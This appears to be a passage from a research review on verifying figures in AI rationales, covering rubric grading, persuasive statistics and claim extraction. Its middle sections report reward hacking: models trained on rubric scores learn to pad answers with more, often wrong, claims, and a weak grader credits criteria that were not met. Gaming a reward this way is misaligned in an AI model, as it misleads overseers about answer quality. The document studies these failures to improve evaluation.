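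Where a rubric had criteria relevant to the changed figure, they helped only moderately. Judged one at a time, these criteria had an AUROC of 0.638 for changed thresholds and 0.616 for changed doses. The 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across questions were at chance for both error types (0.501 and 0.511). The team counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, so some of the relevant criteria may not have specified a dose. The samples are also small, with 22 questions for thresholds and 33 for doses.

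An answer with a wrong threshold scored higher than the original in 12.3% of the HealthBench pairs. The grader judges every criterion separately for each answer, and it sometimes changes its verdict on criteria unrelated to the error. When the researchers repeated the grading on another day, only 86.9% of the pairs had the same outcome. The same noise must account for a good deal of the 15.8% of pairs in which the original scored higher. The results for fabricated evidence were also nearly even, at 18.8% against 15.6%, and there a grader's bias toward precise detail may add to the noise.

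Adding criteria to a rubric does not solve the problem unless they concern the right facts. HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties (correlation −0.31) but no higher AUROC (correlation 0.01). When the extra criteria broke a tie, they favoured the faulty answer about as often as the sound one.

Planted errors differ from those that models make on their own. When a model relies on an outdated guideline, its answer may contain other outdated statements besides the old value, and one of those might fail a criterion. The team also compared each altered answer with an original that nobody had verified. If o3 had already given a wrong threshold, the edit would have replaced one error with another, or even corrected it by accident. Unverified originals could lower the measured AUROC a little, but they can't explain why scores stay the same in 72% of pairs.

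### Naming the error type, or searching for evidence

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first turned each of the 13 error types into a criterion, so the grader had to look for invented evidence, wrong doses and so on. On a subset of HealthBench, the grader then caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of needless advice to seek urgent care and 61.8% of treatment errors.

The grader also often flagged real evidence as fabricated, especially studies published after its training data ended, which it could not recognise. With a criterion such as "cites no invented studies", the grader looks at the citation but has nothing to check it against. Farrow and colleagues point out that even this test favoured the method, because the criteria described the errors the team had planted.

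The second remedy used outside evidence, gathered with a simplified version of SAFE, which splits an answer into claims, turns each claim into a search query and uses a model to judge whether the results support the claim. The team ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the two versions had tied on the rubric, excluding errors of omission because they add no claim to check.

The program isolated the planted error as a separate claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported. It therefore caught about 78% of the planted errors, none of which had changed the rubric score. Dosage errors and fabricated evidence were among the types it handled best.

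The program also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since o3 makes mistakes too, but nobody checked them. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because 78% counts flags on one particular claim and 55.3% counts answers with a flag anywhere. An altered answer still contains nearly all of the original's claims, so it would often get a flag even if the program missed the planted error. A developer who rejected every flagged answer would also reject more than half of the originals. The method is more useful for telling a human reviewer which claims to look up, though the reviewer would have to work through many flags of unknown quality. Farrow and colleagues think a curated collection of clinical texts would work better than a general web search, but they did not try one because of the cost.

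### What rubrics do well, and who writes them

A rubric score measures whether an answer contains what the rubric requires. This is useful because an answer with no wrong figures is still bad if it fails to send a patient with chest pain to hospital, and rubrics were good at detecting that kind of failure. Criteria written for a particular question also make grading more consistent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 87.6% of the time on such criteria, compared with 70.7% on HealthBench's general ones.

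Asking a judge which answer is better, without giving it any criteria, can produce bad results. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections, covering chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. They looked for pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-4o-mini, judging without a rubric, chose the better answer in only 40.2% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Systems that wrote a rubric and then applied it reached about 58%.

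Zhang and colleagues then gave the judges rubrics written by human experts instead. For each rubric, two annotators worked independently, seeing the instruction but neither of the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions into a short list of yes-or-no questions. The accuracy gap between human-written and model-written rubrics was 27%. Models could check an instruction's stated requirements, but they often failed to work out unstated ones, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Using more computation for model-written rubrics brought little further improvement.

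These pairs do not isolate wrong figures, so the 27% does not estimate how many of them a model-written rubric would miss. It does suggest that models are poor at anticipating what a rubric should cover, and poor coverage was also the main weakness in the medical benchmarks. A model-written criterion can also contain a wrong figure. If the model that writes the rubric learned the older guideline, it may write "gives the cut-off as 175 beats per minute", and the rubric will then penalise every answer with the right value.

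### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them against the rubric, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. If no criterion mentions a cut-off, two answers that differ only in giving it as 170 or 175 get the same score, so training does not favour the correct one.

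Training a model on rubric scores may also encourage it to state more facts of uncertain quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from a collection used for such training. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that came from criteria that reward a specific assertion. Criteria for whether the statements in an answer are true carried 3.6%. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% for content that should be present and 7.8% for correctness.

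Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions with such rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of the two graders in their experiments, supplied the reward. They had three stronger models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they were not.

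| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters. Answers to a given question that met more of the content criteria also contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly varied with the number of criteria met (−0.01). Most likely, training taught the model to say more, and more statements brought more errors. Someone checking a rationale still has more figures to look up, and a larger number of them are wrong.

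The ratings are weakened by the fact that the judges were models with no reference documents, so they assessed correctness from memory. They were also told to pay special attention to false claims, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The researchers trained only once in each configuration, and they describe the link between the rubric's make-up and the loss of accuracy as a correlation. The same trained model's factual correctness fell less on HealthBench's own questions, from 4.78 to 4.36.

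A weak grader makes this problem worse. In a second medical run, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked at regular intervals the criteria it newly marked as satisfied. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new successes early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, 29% of the wrongly credited cases occurred because the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the exact point the criterion required. A grader that matches this loosely could pass a cut-off of 175 when the criterion specifies 170.

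Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model's measured reward rises while the quality it should represent stays the same or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study it by building known biases into a grader and observing when the model in training begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never optimises against the same list twice. That may stop a model from tailoring its answers to particular criteria, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The paper measures success by comparing the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader on the same criteria, and both graders can miss a wrong figure that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects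 in the rubric before training starts, which is a more promising approach to this problem. For thresholds and doses, the repaired rubric would have to include the correct values, which someone would have to get from the authoritative source.

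## How precise figures persuade automated judges and human readers

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong figures often go unnoticed, but they do not test whether an answer gets credit simply for including a figure, because replacing 170 with 175 leaves the answer equally precise. Fabricated evidence is a closer test because it adds a detail, and it raised rubric scores about as often as it lowered them. But those graders applied fixed criteria, and a judge or reader deciding which account to believe has more freedom to be swayed by a precise figure. Testing for that effect requires at least three versions of the same claim: one without statistics, one with sound statistics and one with bad statistics.

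### A flawed statistic alone and among four sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran such an experiment at Amazon with six models. Each model acted as an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates, and had to give one of its own. The chats were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of an infection in a county.

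One analyst presented the same estimate in six ways. One version gave only the estimate. Three added a sound method, with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible statistics. The other two described a method that did not suit the task, one with statistics and one without.

The impossible statistics contradict the analyst's description of the study. For retention, the analyst reports 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.0088, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than fifty times as wide as the reported one.

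The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 for the advertising campaign. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the advertising had no effect. The experiment covered 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. For prevalence, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between waste-water and clinical data, although measurement noise should limit it to about 0.75. Published correlations reach 0.87, above that limit, so 0.97 can't be called impossible.

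Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the claim alone and asked it to review the statistics. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted a detection only when a model named the actual flaw. They then measured the analyst's share of influence in the four-source chats. This share is how far the model's estimate moved when the analyst switched between a high and a low figure, as a percentage of the movement that all four sources caused. If a model weighted the sources equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

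| Model | Retention: named the flaw alone | Retention: share with no / valid / impossible statistics | Prevalence: named the flaw alone | Prevalence: share with no / valid / impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 72 / 60 | 96% | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 66 / 44 | 97% | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 48 / 43 | 84% | 51 / 62 / 68 |
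| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 33 / 44 / 40 | 93% | 55 / 63 / 65 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 97% | 35 / 65 / 51 | 75% | 74 / 90 / 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 62 / 46 | 20% | 61 / 69 / 76 |

The prevalence results are the clearest sign that a bad figure can make a source more persuasive. Five of the six models usually named the flaw when they saw the claim alone, yet all six gave the analyst more weight with the impossible correlation (0.97) than with the valid one (0.71). The higher correlation would be better evidence if it were real, and the models apparently treated it as real.

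The retention results are more mixed. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same weight as when the analyst cited no statistics. They apparently ignored the absurd interval and didn't hold it against the analyst. The other three models gave the interval partial weight. In the advertising chats, no model named the flaw more than 23% of the time, even when the claim stood alone, so the models gave the claim weight mostly because they didn't know the rule.

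Pradhan and Goley's main figure combines all three scenarios and covers chats in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else. In those chats, impossible statistics produced about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

Precise numbers might draw a model's estimate towards them without making the source seem more credible. To rule this out, the researchers also asked each model which source it would rely on most, without requiring an estimate. Adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the analyst's share of first choices from 74% to 90% for Haiku and from 62% to 76% for Qwen, but lowered it from 97% to 84% for Opus. In the retention chats, Opus named the analyst as the least trustworthy source 31% of the time.

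### Noticing the flaw and using it anyway

The models seldom raised the problem in their written reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4, whose reasoning the provider does not release. The models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of the retention chats and the correlation in 1% to 6% of the prevalence chats.

Models often endorsed the analyst even when they had doubts about the statistic. When they questioned the interval in the retention cases, Haiku still endorsed the analyst 77% of the time, Opus 65% and Sonnet 48%. In one prevalence chat, Opus suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might come from overfitting, then cited it as a reason to rely on the analyst. The classifier's labels are rough. One of the researchers read 100 cases and marked 24 as questioning the statistic. The classifier marked 21, only 13 of which were among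 his 24.

Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions. Telling the models to think critically did almost nothing. A second prompt told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and a third gave a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. The researchers measured the analyst's pull as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others).

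If the others average 46%, the analyst says 75% and the model answers 65%, the pull is (65 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 19/29, or about 0.66. The table shows the pull for chats in which nobody agreed with the analyst.

| Model | Impossible statistics: no prompt / verify / checklist | Valid statistics: no prompt / verify / checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.50 |
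| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.55 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.54 |

Models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but their numbers support a milder conclusion. The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, though a developer can write such a checklist only after guessing what the errors will be. The plain request to verify widened the gap for Opus but barely changed it for the other five models.

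The researchers also checked whether the activations of Qwen and OLMo, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, showed signs of the flaw. They trained a simple classifier on one scenario and tested it on another. With the claim alone, it separated valid from impossible statistics (averaging 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance), but in the four-source chats it was close to chance (0.52 and 0.56). OLMo's activations still reflected the odd retention interval in those chats, since a classifier trained and tested on retention alone scored 0.995, but they seem to have lacked a general signal that a statistic is invalid.

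In the experiment, a model weighed sources rather than grading rationales, and a judge reviewing a single rationale may be more critical. In another respect, the test was easier than checking a rationale. A careful reader can find the retention error by arithmetic from the analyst's message alone, but a cut-off of 175 contains no such clue.

### Judges agree on specificity more than on accuracy

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes. Their main analysis leaves out two small models that kept choosing whichever answer came second. When two of the remaining judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 92% of the time on which was more specific. They agreed only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, while coin-flipping would produce 50% agreement.

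These percentages cover only verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Both judges gave a stable verdict on specificity in 44% of the disputed cases, but on factual accuracy in only 16%. The gap makes sense because the text alone shows which answer has more numbers and names, but checking whether they are right takes outside knowledge.

A judge may recognise that an answer is more specific and still prefer another. For one question about home workouts, all 19 judges found the second answer more specific, but eight of them preferred the first. The judges also differed considerably in how strongly each attribute predicted their choices.

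A judge that nearly always chose the more specific answer might still be choosing it for other reasons, since specific answers also tend to be fuller and better explained. Cao and colleagues fitted weights that predict a judge's choices from its attribute ratings, but such weights cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effects of these other qualities. Separating them would require adding a figure to an answer, or removing one, and changing nothing else. Pradhan and Goley's versions with and without statistics come close to this test, and they suggest that figures do make text more persuasive to some models, at least when the model is comparing sources.

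### Explanations that reassure the reader

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether fluent explanations help a reader judge a prediction. The only readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for non-experts.

The predictions came from a separate program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models wrote explanations of 60 forecasts, based on the program's inputs and how much each input contributed. The simulated readers then estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always had the underlying data and, in some conditions, also had an explanation.

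As a control, the researchers used explanations written for a different week. These were fluent and detailed, but described the wrong forecast.

| Explanation | Correct estimates of the error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Readers' accuracy did not change reliably. Their confidence rose slightly with the right explanation (p = 0.002) and perhaps with the control, an explanation of another week's forecast (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text was about. The data fit that conclusion, but the effects are about a tenth of a point and the control result is borderline. Still, the wrong explanation did not make readers less confident, even though they had the correct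 data in front of them.

The effect was larger in a further experiment, in which the researchers corrupted the program's inputs so that its forecasts became unreliable. The language models explained these forecasts as if nothing were wrong. The simulated readers flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. Explanations also raised the share of sound forecasts that readers correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%, so they seem to have made readers more likely to call a forecast reliable whether or not it was.

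The explanations in this last experiment described the corrupted inputs accurately, so they show that a coherent account can hide a problem but not that an invented number does. It is also unclear whether people would react the same way, although Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations.

Direct evidence on how people respond to precision is older. Pradhan and Goley cite a 2012 study by Eriksson in which meaningless equations made non-experts rate research more highly. They also claim that people, unlike models, stop trusting precise figures once they recognise that the precision is impossible, but their experiment had no human participants.

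### What people prefer in a rationale

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, asked which qualities of a rationale predict that people will prefer it. They used human choices between pairs of answers from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, mostly on questions in mathematics and logic. Three language models and three of the researchers scored the answers on 12 attributes. The team then trained a program to predict the human choices from the scores and ranked the attributes by their influence on its predictions.

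Two collections and four sets of scores gave eight rankings. Correctness was among the top five attributes in all eight, and completeness in seven. Plausibility, which Li and colleagues define as sounding right "regardless of truth", made the top five in five rankings. Hallucination, meaning information that is not in the source or context, did not make the top five in any ranking.

The ranking suggests that people favour correct rationales when they can check the steps themselves, which a doctor reading an unfamiliar cut-off cannot do. It does not show that people are indifferent to invented facts, because a mathematics question leaves little room for an invented study or guideline, and the correctness score may already reflect any that appear. The ranking is also correlational, so it cannot show that plausibility itself wins votes.

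### When precision is a fair sign of knowledge

Trusting precise figures is often sensible because people usually need to have read a guideline to give its cut-off. Otherwise, they will usually say "a fast rate" or admit they don't know. Pradhan and Goley similarly accept that, in published text, the vocabulary of careful analysis usually accompanies good work, and that it is reasonable to give weight to a sound method.

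How far the inference goes depends on how often people or models without the knowledge also give precise figures. By Bayes' rule,

odds of knowledge after seeing the figure = odds before × P(figure | knows) / P(figure | doesn't know).

Suppose that doctors who know a cut-off state an exact figure 90% of the time, and doctors who don't know it state one 10% of the time. If a doctor is equally likely to know the cut-off or not, an exact figure raises the probability that the doctor knows it from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that a language model states an exact figure 90% of the time when it has learned the value reliably and 80% of the time when it has not. An exact figure then raises the probability that the model has learned the value reliably only from 50% to 53%.

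These percentages are illustrative, but models can come close to the second case. Li and Liu's finance-trained models, for example, wrote exact sums about passages that contained none.

A precise figure is still useful evidence when a model could hardly have produced it without the right information. If a rationale gives the pacemaker patient's atrial rate as 172, and the log also has 172, the model almost certainly took the figure from the log. But this inference depends on the match, so a reader has to check the log before making it.

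Telling models to leave out figures would be a poor remedy, because a doctor can look up "at least 175 beats per minute" and find that it is wrong, but cannot do the same with "a fast atrial rate".

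## Extracting checkable claims from a rationale

A doctor can spot a cut-off in a paragraph and look it up, but software first needs to turn the text into atomic claims, a step called claim extraction. An atomic claim is one statement that a reader can understand and judge true or false on its own. If no claim includes a figure, the verifier will never check it. In the search-based test by Farrow and colleagues, about one in nine planted errors never became a claim of its own.

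### From three sentences to four claims

Suppose the rationale about the pacemaker patient reads: "The pacemaker recorded an atrial rate of 172 beats per minute, which is reassuring. The ESC defines atrial high-rate episodes, which can point to undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, as having a rate of at least 175. This one falls short of it."

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that would handle this text in four steps. First, a program splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each one, such as the question and the neighbouring sentences, and then a language model carries out the other three steps.

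The second step is selection. The model identifies the parts of each sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, and removes the rest. Here it would remove "which is reassuring", because that is an opinion.

The third step, disambiguation, deals with words and grammar that have more than one meaning. "This one" refers to the patient's episode, and "it" refers to the rate of 175. The model accepts a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. This keeps misreadings out of the claims, but it's risky with rationales because the dropped sentence may contain the wrong cut-off. A developer could send such sentences to a human reviewer instead.

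In the last step, decomposition, the model writes the claims and puts anything it inferred from the context in square brackets. The result might be:

1. The pacemaker recorded an atrial rate of 172 beats per minute [in this patient].
2. Atrial high-rate episodes can point to undiagnosed atrial fibrillation.
3. The ESC defines atrial high-rate episodes by [an atrial] rate of at least 175 [beats per minute].
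4. 172 is below 175.

The brackets are useful because a detail the model inferred is more likely to be wrong than one it copied. In the third claim, they show that the rationale included the number 175 but not its unit.

### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues published the basic method, FActScore, in 2023. They had models write biographies, broke the text into atomic facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes FActScore's extraction as specific to biographies. Biographies are an easy case because most of their sentences state facts about one known person.

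In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with SAFE, which adds instructions to FActScore's prompt, then rewrites vague references using the rest of the answer and removes claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also removed many checkable claims. Their 2024 method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims from the start. It gives the model the surrounding sentences as context, so the model can write self-contained claims in one pass.

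Claimify split the work into separate steps again and added the test for ambiguity. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, earlier methods either ignored ambiguity or assumed the context would always resolve it.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to do the whole extraction in a single call for each sentence. Before writing any claims, the model lists the relationships they must preserve, including comparison, negation, time and attribution. This step could help with figures, because a cut-off usually involves a comparison, and a statement of its source is an attribution.

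### What a claim about a number has to keep

A numerical claim is complete enough to check when it has seven fields: the quantity, its value, its unit, the comparison sign, the population, any further condition, and the source with its version. The table lists them for the third claim.

| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Atrial rate that defines a high-rate episode | Second sentence of the rationale |
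| Value | 175 | Second sentence |
| Unit | Beats per minute | First sentence |
| Comparison | At least | Second sentence |
| Population | Patients with a device that logs the atrial rhythm | The doctor's question |
| Condition | None given | Missing |
| Source and version | ESC, presumably the edition in force | Second sentence, with the edition inferred |

The extractor should leave the condition blank because the rationale doesn't give one. The ESC's definition does include a condition, the duration of the episode, but filling it in would make the claim more complete than the text it came from.

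Some extraction prompts already cover parts of this list. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use a VeriScore-style prompt that tells the model to preserve dates, quantities and names. *TASCopilot* (2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering research whose developers changed the prompt after reviewers had examined the first results. The new prompt tells the model to keep temperature ranges whole, store the material under study separately from the value, and give a short exact quotation for every fact.

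Real errors occur in most of these fields. Masimov and colleagues classified 59 distinct, clinician-confirmed errors in model answers about ESC guidelines. Of these, 25 were wrong thresholds, doses or boundaries, eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, six applied a correct statement to the wrong population, and six cited a part of a guideline that did not contain the stated content. The other 14 mostly concerned the strength of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". An extractor for guidelines therefore has to keep the verb as well as the number.

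The extractor can also change the value. If it is a language model that learned the current guideline, it may write 170 where the rationale has 175, and the verifier will then approve a claim that is not in the rationale. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an extractor that corrects a wrong date of birth, so that an inaccurate biography gets a high score.

To prevent this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell the model to copy claims word for word. But this leaves pronouns unresolved. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a compromise for reviewers' comments. The model first copies a passage exactly, and a program discards it if it doesn't occur in the original. The model then rewrites the passage as a checkable statement. With rationales, a program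 could also check whether the digits in the rewritten claim match those in the copied passage, as they normally should.

Removing duplicates can also lose figures. Jafari and colleagues merge near-duplicate facts from their reference texts, and many extractors do the same with claims. If a rationale gives the cut-off as 170 in one sentence and 175 in another, a program might keep only one of the two claims because their wording is nearly identical. The reader would then not see that the rationale contradicts itself. To prevent this, Masimov and colleagues never grouped claims with different numbers together in their audit.

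### How a lost qualifier reverses the verdict

The ASSERT trial counted episodes above 190 beats per minute, but if the extractor leaves out the trial and writes "high-rate episodes are those above 190 beats per minute", the ESC guideline contradicts the claim. Leaving out context can also make a false claim look supported. Suppose a rationale wrongly gives 30 seconds as the minimum duration for episodes in a pacemaker log. If the extractor left out the pacemaker, a passage about atrial fibrillation on an electrocardiogram would appear to support the claim.

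Leaving out the population makes the claim ambiguous. "The cut-off is 190" could mean that the cut-off is 190 for some group of patients or for all of them. The first reading is weaker than the original claim, so evidence can support it even when the original is false. Evidence can also refute the second reading when the original is true, because that reading is stronger. The verifier cannot tell which reading matches the rationale.

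A lost comparison sign can hide an error too. If a rationale wrongly gives the ESC's criterion as "above 170" and the extractor shortens it to "the cut-off is 170", the claim looks correct. Masimov and colleagues found a real error of this kind, a systolic blood pressure target that excluded 130 mmHg although the guideline's range includes it. A claim that kept only the number 130 would have hidden the mistake. Losing the sign can also make a true claim look false. "High-rate episodes have an atrial rate of at least 170" becomes false without "at least", since many episodes are faster.

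### What general extractors can miss in a rationale

Researchers developed most of these methods for biographies and answers to general questions. A rationale also applies facts to a case and works towards a conclusion, which creates several further problems.

Masimov and colleagues had their extractor label each claim as either a guideline fact or specific to the patient, because guidelines can't confirm a patient's details, such as an atrial rate of 172. Their program marked every patient-specific claim as unverifiable, so that it wouldn't flag one merely for being absent from the guidelines.

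Their definition of "patient-specific" includes inferences about the individual, so a wrong cut-off could be missed. The sentence "this patient's rate falls short of the ESC's cut-off of 175" is an inference about the patient, but it also contains a claim about the guideline. If the extractor labels the whole sentence patient-specific before splitting it, the 175 may go unchecked.

A more useful label would record what kind of evidence could settle the claim. The extractor in *Learning Checklists* does this for peer reviews, where the options are the paper under review, other literature, the world, or nothing. For rationales, suitable options would be the patient's record, an authoritative source, a calculation, or nothing. In the example, the pacemaker log would settle the first claim, medical sources would settle the second and third, and a calculation would settle the fourth.

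**Implied thresholds.** A rationale may apply a cut-off without stating it, as in "at 172 beats per minute, this is too slow to count". This implies a cut-off above 172, which is wrong because the ESC's figure is 170. More generally, a rationale that treats a rate *r* as meeting the rate criterion implies a cut-off of at most *r*, and one that rejects a patient at rate *r* on the rate alone implies a cut-off above *r*.

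An extractor could record this as an inferred claim, but one that only copies would miss it. Even the inferred claim exposes the error only when the patient's rate is at least 170 but below 175. If a model relied on a cut-off of 175 and the patient's rate was 190, the rationale would imply only that the cut-off is at most 190, which is true.

**Intermediate steps.** Suppose the log gives an average of 349 milliseconds between atrial beats, and the model divides 60,000 by 349 to get 172 beats per minute. The 172 appears in neither the log nor the guideline, so a program should repeat the calculation instead of searching for the number. If the rationale says only "this gives 172", the extractor has to find what the number measures and its unit in earlier lines.

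A model may also mention a figure without asserting it. For example, "If the cut-off were 190, as in ASSERT, the answer would be clear" does not give 190 as the ESC's cut-off. An extractor that drops the "if" would create a false claim and attribute it to the model. The same error can occur when the model proposes a value early in its working and later withdraws it. The extractor should therefore record whether the model asserts, supposes or rejects each figure.

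**Hedged figures.** *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, filters out speculative statements after extraction. In a rationale, this filter might remove "the cut-off is probably 175", even though the model used that figure to reject the patient. Masimov and colleagues told the model not to hedge, because vague wording can help an error get past the verifier. That suits an experiment, but it can't help with a rationale that already exists. In ordinary use, it would also remove a warning that the doctor might want.

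A hedge can express doubt about an exact value, as in "I think the cut-off is 175", or make the value itself approximate, as in "The cut-off is about 175". In the first case, the extractor can write the plain claim and record the doubt separately. In the second, a lenient verifier might reasonably accept the claim because the correct figure is close. But the patient's rate of 172 lies between 175 and the correct figure, and the rationale rejected the patient by treating 175 as an exact limit. The extractor should then record 175 as the limit that the rationale applied, even if the wording was approximate.

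### How researchers test extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson evaluate extracted claims on three measures. Faithfulness to the text means that the original sentence, read in its context, entails the claim. Coverage means that the claims include everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest. Decontextualisation means that a claim can be understood on its own and keeps its original meaning.

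A claim can be faithful to its source sentence and still leave out the numbers. For example, an extractor could turn "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes, which is faithful because it follows from the sentence. A coarse coverage measure, which only checks whether the extractor found a factual claim in the sentence, would also miss this omission. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore break each sentence into individual details and check whether the claims include each one.

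One way to test decontextualisation is to write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then search for evidence and reach a verdict on each version separately. Missing context counts against a claim only if it changes the verdict. "The court" in a claim about the 2000 Florida recount needs no explanation if only one court fits. In the pacemaker case, the claim "atrial high-rate episodes require at least 175 beats per minute" would fail the test, because a search for it could find a study that supports it, while a search that names the 2024 ESC guidelines should find evidence against it.

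One study compared four extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. DnD, a 2024 method, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The last column shows how often claims had adequate context when the evidence came from Google.

| Method | Claims | Faithful to the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
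| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims were the most faithful, but they left out nearly half of the checkable details. Claimify best balanced faithfulness and coverage, though it missed about one detail in eight. The four methods differed little in how well their claims preserved context. The short and full versions of a claim got opposite verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the other methods' claims. Some of these reversals may have happened because two separate searches returned different pages. In another 7.9% of Claimify's cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. A figure could pass in the same way if the supporting passage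 was about a different group of patients.

Claimify's own developers ran the comparison, and it covers a single collection of answers. A language model did most of the scoring. To check it, Metropolitansky and Larson labelled small samples by hand. Their labels differed from the model's on faithfulness for 5 of 80 claims and matched 97% of its coverage labels across 80 sentences.

Extractors in practical use may miss more claims than Claimify did. *Peerify* uses Qwen3-4B, a small model, because larger models would have been expensive to run on so much text. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Its reported precision was 0.889, which together with the F1 implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. Extractors also produce claims that don't need checking. In *WildClaims* (2025), a study of real conversations with chatbots, people judged 40% of one extractor's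 claims and 64% of another's to be worth checking.

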